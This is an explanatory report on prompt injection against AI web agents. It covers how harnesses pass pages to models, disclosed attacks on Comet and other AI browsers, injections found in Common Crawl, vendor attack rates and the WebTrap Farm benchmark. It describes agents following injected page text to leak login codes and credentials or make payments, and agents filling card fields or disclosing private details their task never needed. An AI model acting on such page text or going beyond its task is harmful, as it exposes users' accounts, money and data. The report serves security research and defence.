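# Inferring user intent from web pages: how reliable it is when a page may carry prompt injection

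## What the software below the model can know about the user's wishes

A web agent is a system in which a language model reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Some agents are built into a browser, as in Perplexity's Comet, while others, such as the open-source framework Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. The user describes a task in plain language, and the agent carries it out on one or more sites, often in a browser signed in to the user's accounts.

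The pages that a web agent reads contain text by many people besides the site's owner. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text or images where the model will read them, such as in a review, comment, advertisement or shared document, to make it serve the attacker's aims. The model may then act against user intent, meaning what the user wants done, including unstated limits such as a budget.

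Developers want a check on the model's choices that does not rely on the model's own judgement. The ordinary software that carries out those choices is an obvious place for one, but the check is limited by the information that software receives.

### One step of an agent's work

The harness is the code around the model that passes it the task and the page and turns its decisions into browser operations. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into four stages: interpreting the goal, perceiving the page, planning, and executing the action. Suppose the task is to put a blue kettle in the basket of an online shop.

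The harness first passes on the user's task, sometimes in the user's exact words. In 85% of the open-source projects that Wu and colleagues surveyed, however, a model converts those words into structured objectives beforehand, so even the planning stage may work from a paraphrase.

Next the harness turns the page into something a model can read. When a browser loads a page, it builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of all the page's elements, such as containers, headings, links, form fields and buttons. From this it derives the accessibility tree, a simpler version made for screen readers, in which each element has a role, such as "button", and a name, such as "Add to basket". The harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) prints each element of this tree as text, with an ID, role and name. Other harnesses send a screenshot,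 and some send both. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), version 0.13 of Browser Use gives the model a screenshot, a numbered list of interactive elements, the page's address, the open tabs and a memory of earlier steps.

The format in which an agent receives a page affects what an attacker can show the model. A text version may include off-screen elements, as *Whose Agent Are You* (2026) points out, while an agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to find them. The text version can therefore give the model text that the user never sees.

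The model then replies with an action, such as clicking element 41, typing specific words or going to an address. An agent that works from screenshots gives coordinates instead of an element number. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes the common design known as ReAct, in which the model chooses one action, receives the result together with the user's goal, and then chooses the next. No full list of intended actions exists beforehand, so the software below the model has no plan to compare a click with.

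The last component is the action executor, the part of the harness that performs the click. *WebFovea* (2026), an agent that works from screenshots, can affect the browser only through a single function. The browser attaches the user's cookies to whatever request follows, and the shop receives an order or a basket update in the user's name. These tools normally run signed in. Playwright, a browser automation tool that many agents use, keeps login state between sessions by default, and Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, describes a mode that controls the Chrome window the user already has open, including its logins.

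### What reaches the executor

The executor can have detailed information about the page but often has none about the task. Playwright's click tool takes an element reference from the latest snapshot of the page and has no field for the user's instruction. Browser Use's *Available Tools* lists similar actions for the 0.x versions, including clicking an element by its index and typing into a form field. Developers could add their own actions to those versions. According to Browser Use's documentation, such a function could request the browser session, a direct debugging connection to Chrome, a language model for reading pages, the file system, a list of available files, and a flag for sensitive data, but the task is not among the listed objects. With the browser session, a function can look up any element and read its text.

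Newer harnesses have changed the form of the action but have not closed this gap. Version 1.0 of Browser Use, released on 10 November 2026, has no built-in click. According to Browser Use, the model writes Python code that drives the browser, and a developer's own tool gets only the arguments the model passes to it. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* (2026) describes a similar change, with the model writing code against Chrome's debugging interface. Checking single actions probably becomes harder, because the software below the model receives a small program instead of a named operation on a numbered element.

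Browser Use 1.0 compares the agent's actions with the task only after the run, when any order the agent placed has already gone through. Zunic describes a "judge", one more request to the same model, which reviews the trace and can report that it detected a prompt injection.

The harness holds the user's task, and a designer can have it pass the task to the executor. But the executor would then have to decide whether pressing a particular button fits a task written in English, which takes interpretation. A rule can settle a few cases, such as when the task names an exact amount or account. For most tasks, the judgement has to come from another model, the website or the user.

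### Who writes a web page

In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) sort page content into four groups by source. The site's developer writes the menus and buttons, other users write reviews and comments, marketplace sellers write product listings, and outside parties supply advertisements and embedded posts. All four kinds may appear on the kettle's product page. An attacker can add text to that page by posting a review, without breaking into the shop's site.

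Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 per site among the thousand most popular sites. The browser does not keep a usable record of who wrote what. When an advertiser's script adds a paragraph to a shop's page, the browser attributes that paragraph to the shop. Iqbal traced each element on 1,270 real pages to the script that had created or changed it, and found that the browser's standard attribution assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Recovering provenance, the record of whether a piece of text came from the user, the developer or someone else, therefore requires extra machinery.

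Relying on page structure instead of running text only partly avoids the problem. Browsers enforce some of the structure, so that part deserves some trust. A link navigates and a form submits its fields, whatever the words around them. But much of the rest is text that somebody typed, such as a button's accessible name, a section's class name or an image's alternative text. Usually that was the developer, but a site may also copy in a stranger's words. Villa and Tan give the example of a user's display name that serves as the alternative text of a profile picture. In a newer case, pages register their own tools for agents and supply the tools' names and descriptions, which Playwright's guide advises developers to treat as untrusted input.

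A page's structure can also mislead without an attacker. An attribute from ARIA, the web's accessibility standard, can turn a plain container into a button, and a script can give a custom element any behaviour. Iqbal also notes that a hidden form field is absent from the accessibility tree, although the browser submits it with the form, so an agent that reads only the tree can send data it has never been shown. Villa and Tan observe that the same click command may complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement, depending on the site, so working out what a click means requires reading a structure entangled with untrusted content.

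### Three questions that a check may answer

Products and papers described as checking an agent's actions may address any of three questions: whether a page contains an injection, what a control on the page will do, and whether the user wanted that done. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

In the kettle example, the task is to put the kettle in the basket. The page offers "Add to basket" and "Buy now", which charges the stored card at once. Nobody has tampered with the page, but the model picks "Buy now" by mistake. A scanner for injected text correctly finds none, and a program that analyses the button correctly identifies that it places an order, but neither result shows that the user did not want one.

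If only the task changes, to "buy the blue kettle", the click is right, even though the scanner's report and the analysis of the button are the same. Because the page is identical in both cases, no method that uses only the page can tell them apart. At best, it can estimate what visitors to such a page usually come to do.

An action can still be what the user wanted even if the page contains an injection. Suppose someone writes a product review that includes a line asking AI assistants to recommend the reviewer's blog. The page now contains an injection, but "Add to basket" is still the button the user wanted clicked. A system that halts whenever its scanner flags an injection would block that click.

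Published tests include examples of each mismatch. Wu and colleagues recorded unsafe actions in runs with no injected text or deceptive content. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested a case in which the task authorised access to one account but the page, which carried no attack text, requested access to another. One of the two models approved access to the account the page requested. Iqbal's INTACT system enforces limits on what each element can do. Because the page holds no record of the user's intent, the system prompts the user for decisions that can't be made from the page alone, such as whether to use an outside company's booking form.

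Even software that has the user's task cannot always tell whether the user wanted a particular action. Hossen also gave an agent the task of completing any pending setup steps in a guide, and one step was to register an address that would receive the account's billing events. The user had delegated that kind of work but had never chosen the address. Fake reviews can also mislead an agent without making it depart from its task. If they persuade it to choose a bad kettle, it still does what the task said and exceeds no permission. Villa and Tan say their defence cannot stop such attacks.

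### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program in the agent's position is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. Someone named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

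Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them inadequate. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users may have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files are sensitive too. The underlying problem is that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so nobody can direct the program to a file without holding the right to use that file.

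Hossen draws the parallel with web agents, where the signed-in session supplies the authority and the page supplies the name of the thing to act on. The comparison can also extend to the executor. A command to click element 41 does not show whether the choice of element came from the user's task or from a sentence in a review, just as the compiler's request to open a file did not show on whose behalf it was made.

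### Sessions as proof of intent

Browsers already defend against hostile sites with the same-origin policy. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a page, so the http and https versions of one shop are separate origins. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. A script from one origin generally cannot read another origin's pages, but it can send requests to them, because a ban on sending would also ban links between sites.

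*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) explains that browsers do not isolate resources within an origin from each other, so the same-origin policy does not separate a review from the checkout button on the same page. The policy also restricts scripts, whereas an agent can read a page from one origin and act on another in its next step. Hossen calls the agent a channel between origins that the browser otherwise keeps apart.

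Letting websites send requests through a visitor's browser caused a similar problem long before agents. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes the visitor's browser send a request to an honest site, and the browser adds the visitor's cookies. The honest site carries out the request because it comes with a valid session. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes a 2007 Gmail flaw that let a malicious site issue requests that Gmail treated as the user's own. The paper also describes a particular victim whose mail an attacker had forwarded, but according to a footnote, the victim later repudiated the incident. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues (2013) wrote that such attacks turn browsers into confused deputies.

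The most common defence against cross-site request forgery adds a secret token to each request. The site ties the token to the user's session, and a forger cannot guess it, so the token shows that the request came through the site's own page. Hossen notes that this does not protect against a misled agent, because the agent opens the genuine page and submits the genuine form with the token included.

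Clickjacking is closer to the agent's case because the user really does click a real button. *Clickjacking*, a 2012 paper by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, describes a page that lays an invisible Facebook "Like" button over an offer of a free iPad. A visitor who clicks on the offer "likes" the attacker's site. The same-origin policy does not prevent this. In user studies with 2,064 participants, the paper's attacks succeeded between 43% and 98% of the time. They worked because browsers treat clicks and keystrokes as a clear indication of what the user wants, an assumption stated in the University of Maryland's lecture slides, also titled *Clickjacking*.

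Sites can defend against clickjacking by refusing to load inside another site's frame, and browsers can defend against it by making sure the sensitive button is fully visible. Neither measure helps when an agent opens the page directly, sees the whole button, and clicks it because of something it read. Prompt injection looks more like a related attack that Huang and colleagues classed as social engineering and did not try to prevent, in which misleading content around an unaltered button persuades a person to press it. They also considered asking the user to confirm a suspicious click, but objected that confirmation prompts spoil the experience of one-click buttons and that an attacker can time a double click so that the second click lands on the confirmation.

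### How studies count successful attacks

Most of the evidence on web agents consists of attack success rates, the share of attack runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. A rate means little without the study's definition of that goal. Iqbal reports that 12.8% of attacks got through INTACT's planning stage, against 73.1% for a conventional planner, but those that got through INTACT's could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Hossen counts an attack as successful only when the website completes the action, so a run in which the agent obeys the injected text but the site refuses counts as a failed attack.

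An attack success rate can also be low because the agent is weak. An agent that cannot find the settings page will not change the settings for an attacker either. Wu and colleagues therefore pair each attack with a harmless task that needs the same operations, and credit the agent with a defence only if it can complete the harmless task.

Test results depend as much on the kind of attack as on the scoring. Wu and colleagues use fixed attacks, which are written without regard to the defence under test. Their set includes only methods and contents that at least two earlier works had validated. Adaptive attackers know the defence and adjust to it, for example by revising the injected text after each failure. Villa and Tan include attackers who target their system's labelling over several rounds, and they cite many studies in which adaptive attacks got past defences that rely on the model's resistance.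 Adaptive attacks are the realistic kind on the open web, because a reviewer whose injected text fails can edit it and try again.

Sample size also limits what a test can show. If an attack fails in all of 100 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

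## Attacks on released AI browsers

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two researchers at the browser company Brave, published an attack on Perplexity's Comet that needed only one click from the user. *Agentic Browser Security* describes how a user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment contained text meant for the assistant, hidden behind Reddit's spoiler tag. Comet sent part of the page to its model without distinguishing the user's words from the text of the page, and the model acted on the comment.

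The agent then left Reddit and found the user's email address on their Perplexity account page. It requested a one-time login code and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. With those, the attacker could take over the account.

The same-origin policy did not stop the attack, because the agent itself carried the text from site to site. But the user's task was very clear. Summarising a Reddit post does not require opening Gmail or posting a reply, so even a crude comparison of the agent's actions with the task could have caught this attack. Chaikin and Sahib recommended an independent check of that kind, which Chrome now makes with a second model. They also wanted browsers to keep the user's instructions separate from page content and to ask before sensitive actions such as sending an email. They wrote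 that separation alone would not be enough, since any output from a model that has read an untrusted page may be unsafe.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix, but Brave retested it a day later and found it incomplete. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Testing after publication showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

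Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures pointed to a problem that extended beyond Comet to the whole industry, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working exploits against several more products, which the security firm did not name because their vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure.

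### What agents can read across sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven products in January and February 2026. They wanted to know what an attacker could reach if an injection worked, not to find the cleverest injection. The two University of Washington researchers built test websites on separate origins, asked each agent questions that would reveal which content it had received, and asked the agents to type into pages.

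Much of the study concerns iframes, which are pages embedded inside other pages. Many advertisements are loaded in iframes. The same-origin policy stops an advertisement in an iframe from reading the page around it, but an agent that reads both can copy text from one to the other. In the attack Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe, the user asks the agent to summarize a page, and an injection in the iframe leads the agent to enter the summary into a form the attacker controls. On a webmail site, the summary could include the user's messages.

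| Product | Reads iframes from other origins | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if signed in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in Auto Browse |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
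| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, both from the outer page to the iframe and from the iframe to the outer page. The second direction is less of a threat in practice, because sites with private content usually refuse to load inside another site's frame. They also found the necessary conditions for the attack in three of the other six products, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but did not find a working injection for them.

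In the study's basic test of whether an agent would act on page text, the user's own prompt told the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The study does not measure how often injections succeed, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the refusals offer limited comfort because a more sophisticated injection might still work. They conclude that the separation between sites in the four affected products is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

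Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that can run its own JavaScript in any page or iframe, which none of the other agents did in the tests. Copilot in Edge ignored iframes but was the only agent to read open tabs from other sites without asking permission. It could not type into pages, so an injection would have had fewer ways to send out data from those tabs.

One risk in the study requires no prompt injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined information from different sites in their chat history. If a user visited a phishing page with a false phone number for their bank, the agent might later give that number as the bank's. By then the agent may no longer have a record of where the number came from.

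Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe their attack on Atlas as a full proof of concept. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied when the paper appeared, though a later University of Washington news release lists Perplexity as having declined.

The safest products were also the least capable. Firefox, for example, sends its assistant the text of the outer page only when the user presses a button, and the assistant cannot act on the page. For browsers that do more, Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest isolating agents by origin, recording where everything an agent reads came from, and reserving some actions for the user. They also list inferring the user's intentions as future research. They do not expect warnings to provide much of the protection, because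 earlier studies found that people often overlook or ignore them.

### When the task is to follow the page

In June 2026 the security firm LayerX published an attack that worked on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension. The user asked the agent to play a puzzle game on a malicious page. The game led the agent to treat its usual safety rules as suspended, and the final step took it to the user's work repository on GitHub. All six agents copied login credentials from the repository and passed them to the attacker. The credentials were a harmless test file.

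This attack is harder than Comet's to detect by comparing the agent's actions with the user's task. Someone who plays a game is supposed to follow its rules, so an agent that obeyed the page seemed to be doing what the user had asked. Copying the credentials even served the stated goal of winning. It broke only an unstated limit, that users don't want to give away their passwords to win a puzzle. LayerX recommended that browsers ask the user before reading from a signed-in account and let users limit what an agent can access.

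LayerX had reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. It says only OpenAI has a working fix. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, Anthropic's patch failed, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. This is LayerX's own account, as The Hacker News (2026) noted. LayerX does not say how many times it ran the attack, so its result shows that the attack was possible in each tool but not how reliably it worked.

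### Injected text on the open web

Researchers wrote all the attacks above for demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examined real websites. It searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Because the same phrases appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, two reviewers checked the matches, grouping similar ones, and rejected more than half.

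That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The true number is probably higher, because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages, and Common Crawl has little content that requires a login, where web agents often work. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

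Comet was attacked through strangers' comments, but forum posts, comments and similar contributions accounted for only 1.8% of the Common Crawl injections. Third-party listings such as job advertisements accounted for another 17.6%, and the remaining 80.6% came from the sites' own operators.

Khodayari and colleagues added more injections from two services that scan internet servers, for a total of 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. They sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and one injection could have several.

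| Purpose | Classed as | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or degrading its output | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Manipulating reputation, such as by forcing good reviews | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting confidential data | Offensive | 13 | 10 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 |
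| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | Unspecified | 2,632 | 121 |

The distinction between offensive and defensive injections is unclear. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have both disruptive and data-protecting injections, given how many have each. Site owners probably wrote much of the "offensive" text to feed nonsense to scrapers that copy their sites. Khodayari and colleagues see these injections mainly as part of the conflict between site owners and automated data collection.

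Injected text is often not an attack on the web agent's user. For example, a job application form may include a hidden line that gets AI systems to reveal that they are AI, and a user whose agent fills in the form loses no data as a result.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code. Khodayari and colleagues therefore tested whether a page's format affected how often models followed the injections. They had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, and checked every output by hand. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, but in 1.1% with HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The smallest models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text runs.

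One plausible reason is that plain text removes the signs that a line was hidden. The HTML result is weaker evidence for this because about a fifth of those runs failed, mostly because the pages were too long for the model. Snapshots rarely caused such failures. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The test involved only summaries, so it does not show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

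### Scams aimed at agents

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two live attack campaigns. In the first, a fake documentation site for a Python library used hidden text to present a payment as a routine step in getting an access key. In the second, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake address as the official one.

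The security company Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler also found that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. Those payments may have come from earlier scams, so they do not show that any real agent paid.

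The payment scam exploits the fact that users often don't say whether the agent may spend money. A user who asks an agent to get some software working may or may not be willing to pay a small licence fee. The agent can't infer this from the page, because an honest vendor's site might request the same amount, so it needs either a spending limit or an answer from the user.

In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site if the model also had content from the official site. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source.

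### The rates that vendors publish

In February 2026, VentureBeat wrote that one AI developer, referring to Anthropic, was publishing numbers on prompt injection. The tests of Atlas and Gemini in Chrome described above came from outsiders. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Anthropic's recent attack success rates are much lower than its older ones. According to The Decoder, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a 0% success rate against browser agents across 129 test scenarios. This is strong evidence of progress, though 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

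Interpreting the 0% for Opus 5 requires knowing who the attacker was, how many tries they had at each scenario, and which safeguards were running. In November 2025, Anthropic described testing its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. It tested each model alone, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. The Opus 5 result can be read as continuing that series only if the attacker and safeguards were the same.

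The Decoder also reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan that covered prompt injection in general, not only in browsers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both models faced the same test, so this comparison is more informative than one between different tests.

How often attacks succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, depended heavily on the conditions. VentureBeat reports that none succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

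Such figures can't easily be converted to a common number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 95% of attacks would succeed within 15 tries and practically all within 200. The actual figure of 78.6% suggests that some scenarios are easy to break while others withstand repeated attacks, in proportions that differ from test to test. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 57.1% for Opus 4.6 are not directly comparable, because the first comes from 15 tries at one set of tasks and the second from 200 tries at another.

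## WebTrap Farm: which part of an agent stops an attack

Testing a finished browser shows whether an attack worked, but rarely shows which part of the agent stopped it or let it through. *Harness Matters* (Wu et al., November 2026) examines that question in open-source agents, whose logs anyone can read. The study ran the same attacks through six harnesses with seven models, then traced each failed attack to one of four stages of the agent's work: interpreting the goal, perceiving the page, planning, and executing the action.

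To see how developers build each stage, Wu and colleagues surveyed 68 open-source GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars. Of these, 67.7% turn the page into text, 39.8% use screenshots, and some do both. A single model loop does the planning in 73.0% of projects. The others divide it among several roles, such as one model that writes a plan and another that carries out its steps. The action executor is rule-based in 83.8% of projects, meaning ordinary code translates the planned action into a browser command. In the other 16.2%, it calls a model again, for example to find the element that fits a description such as "the download button".

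The test suite, WebTrap Farm, has 505 attack tasks. In 158 of them, the page contains a prompt injection. Another 187 use deceptive design, such as pop-ups, fake advertisements, extra form fields or pre-ticked boxes. In both groups, the attacker wants the agent to disclose sensitive information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access. In the other 160 tasks, the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful, such as a biased forum post. Those tasks have little to do with untrusted pages, but the study's overall figures include them.

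For page attacks, scripts in the test pages record what the agent clicks and types, so the scores don't depend on the agent's own account. This also works for commercial agents whose inner workings are secret.

### Telling a defence from a failure to finish

Each attack in WebTrap Farm has its paired harmless task. If the attack tries to get the agent to download a file, the paired task removes the malicious content and asks the agent outright to click the download button. A failed attack counts as a defence only if the agent completes the paired task. Otherwise Wu and colleagues put the failure down to weakness and leave it out:

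attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ (successful attacks + successful defences)

Suppose that two agents each fall for 20 of 100 attacks, which a simple count would score as 20%. The first agent can complete the paired task for only 40 of the 80 attacks that fail, so its attack success rate is 20 ÷ 60, or 33.3%. The second agent is more capable and completes 76 of the 80 paired tasks, so its rate is 20 ÷ 96, or 20.8%.

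The harness Agent-E showed enough ability to be scored on 61.33% of the tasks, and Skyvern 2.0 on 85.25%. Without the correction, the attack success rate would have been about 12% for Agent-E and 36% for Skyvern. With it, the rates are 20.24% and 41.99%, so Agent-E still looks safer, but by a factor of two instead of three.

The same problem appears in other studies. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents submit private information that a form doesn't need. Agent-E again had some of the best scores, but it completed only 10% to 20% of the tasks, depending on the scenario, and disclosed unneeded information about the user in 16% to 32% of all runs. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) warns that a weak agent can look "artificially clean" because it fails before it reaches the risky forms.

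Scoring can also overcount successful attacks. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), one scoring method counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. This method gave a success rate of 21.7%, which fell to 1.2% when Shaw rescored the same runs by what the agent had done with the tool. WebTrap Farm is less prone to this error because it checks for a particular button or field value.

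Luck can still affect the results of WebTrap Farm's paired tasks. The harmless task tells the agent directly to press the button, whereas an injection works only if the agent notices and follows it. An agent that overlooks the injected text is scored as if it had resisted the attack, although a small change to the page might have made it notice the text.

### Results by harness and model

Across the six open-source harnesses and seven models, 32.55% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 33.54% for prompt injection, 35.27% for deceptive design and 27.34% for malicious users. Results varied by less than two percentage points on average across three repetitions of the whole test with two of the models.

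| Agent | Prompt injection | Deceptive design | Malicious user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.44% | 54.37% | 24.96% | 42.31% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.79% | 42.83% | 43.49% | 41.99% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 40.55% | 36.17% | 21.17% | 34.08% |
| Browser Use, text only | 35.38% | 37.13% | 25.87% | 33.84% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.04% | 24.02% | 32.75% | 21.80% |
| Agent-E | 25.16% | 23.01% | 8.48% | 20.24% |
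| Claude Computer Use (commercial) | 16.67% | 22.12% | 9.59% | 16.85% |
| Gemini Computer Use (commercial) | 14.29% | 25.51% | 1.45% | 15.14% |

Among the models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate (22.90%) and the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-30B had the highest (41.73%). However, prompt injections alone succeeded more often against Opus 4.5 (36.03%) than against the Qwen model (27.78%). Opus had refused almost all harmful requests from users, so whatever makes a model refuse such requests does not automatically make it ignore instructions injected into a web page.

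The effect of a harness depended on the model inside it. With GPT-4o, Agent-E defended against 83.79% of the attacks and Skyvern 2.0 against 42.89%. Opus 4.5 was the safer model overall, but inside Agent-E it did worse than GPT-4o, at 75.19%. Inside Skyvern 1.0, it had the best result of any combination, at 91.55%. A regression that accounted for repeated use of the same tasks found significant effects of harness, model and their combination.

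The two commercial agents did better than any open-source harness did on average across its seven models, though about a quarter of the deceptive designs still worked on them. Wu and colleagues tested these two agents only with the models they came with, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the harness and how much from the model.

All seven models in the open-source test are older than today's best, so the absolute rates may be too high for a current agent facing the same fixed attacks. Shaw tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with fixed injections in emails, files and databases, and one of 43 succeeded without any added defence. The test was too small to exclude a true rate of around 12%, and it included no web pages.

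The harness seems to matter for newer models too. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 overall in the Claude Code harness and 62.3 in Codex CLI.

The ranking of harnesses is less certain than the finding that they differ. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, tested 500 deceptive pages on GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time against Agent-E, the second-highest rate among five harnesses. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from scoring, because the earlier one counted an attack as soon as the unsafe action appeared in the planner's log, whether or not it took effect on the page. Its tasks also differed. In a fifth of them, the user had asked for the same kind of action as the unsafe one.

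*WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's previous platform, which had no paired tasks. On that platform, Agent-E and SeeAct had almost the same safety scores with GPT-4o, 77.41 and 76.02. In WebTrap Farm, they are 26 points apart with the same model. The paired tasks could explain some of the larger gap, but so could the change in attacks.

### Unsafe actions without injected text

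In the "naive" condition of WebTrap Farm's page attacks, the page has an unsuitable element but no text urging the agent to use it. One example is a credit-card field on a form for choosing a course, where the user's task gives no reason to enter a card number.

Agents often used the element anyway. In the prompt-injection tasks, SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.00% of naive cases and 49.37% of cases with explicit injected text. In the deceptive-design tasks, the text version of Browser Use took the unsafe action in 41.27% of naive cases, compared with 36.30% when the page also tried to persuade it. Wu and colleagues conclude from the logs that stock attack phrases sometimes trigger the model's safety training, while a field without such phrases does not. The agent treats the field's presence as a sign that the task requires it.

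Attack text can still help an attack succeed. *When Bots Take the Bait* tested a course registration form that asked for more than it should. With no added text, the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, averaged over five harnesses. Text that presented the extra step as part of registering for the same course raised this to 78.4%, while text that named a different course lowered it to 48.4%. Averaging over many kinds of wording, as WebTrap Farm's comparison does, can hide how much well-fitted text helps the attacker, because clumsy text gives the attack away.

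A naive page contains no injected text for a classifier to detect. The agent can tell that the card field is out of place only by comparing it with the task.

Agents with other models make similar mistakes. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 computer tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or unwise in context, and the agents kept pursuing their goal in 80.8% of cases on average. Tang and colleagues tested five models from early 2026 on 300 phone tasks without any attacker instructions. The most persistent failure was filling in optional personal details that the task didn't need. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 82.8%, and therefore reached more forms where it could enter unnecessary details.

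Cheong and colleagues studied forms that request something the user has not supplied, such as an order number. Instead of asking the user or leaving the field blank, agents often searched the user's other records. They also found unrelated private information there, and submitted some of it when the form's guidance described extra details as helpful. In a job application scenario, several models made up an email address instead. They disclosed nothing private, but the application failed.

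An agent can also reveal personal facts without typing them. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran Browser Use and another agent framework on the live Amazon and eBay sites, with shopping requests that mixed relevant and irrelevant personal facts. The agents revealed irrelevant facts about five times as often through clicks and navigation as through text, for instance by opening a product category that implied a recent divorce. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant facts beforehand helped, and raised task success by up to 17.9%.

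### Tracing a failed attack to a stage

To find out where defences took effect, Wu and colleagues read 100 logs of successful defences for each harness and listed the signs that a stage was safe or unsafe. The planning stage is unsafe, for example, if the agent adopts an injected instruction as a goal. They labelled the remaining logs automatically, using fixed rules for page perception and GPT-4o for signs that needed interpretation. The labels matched those of human annotators in 98.67% of a sample.

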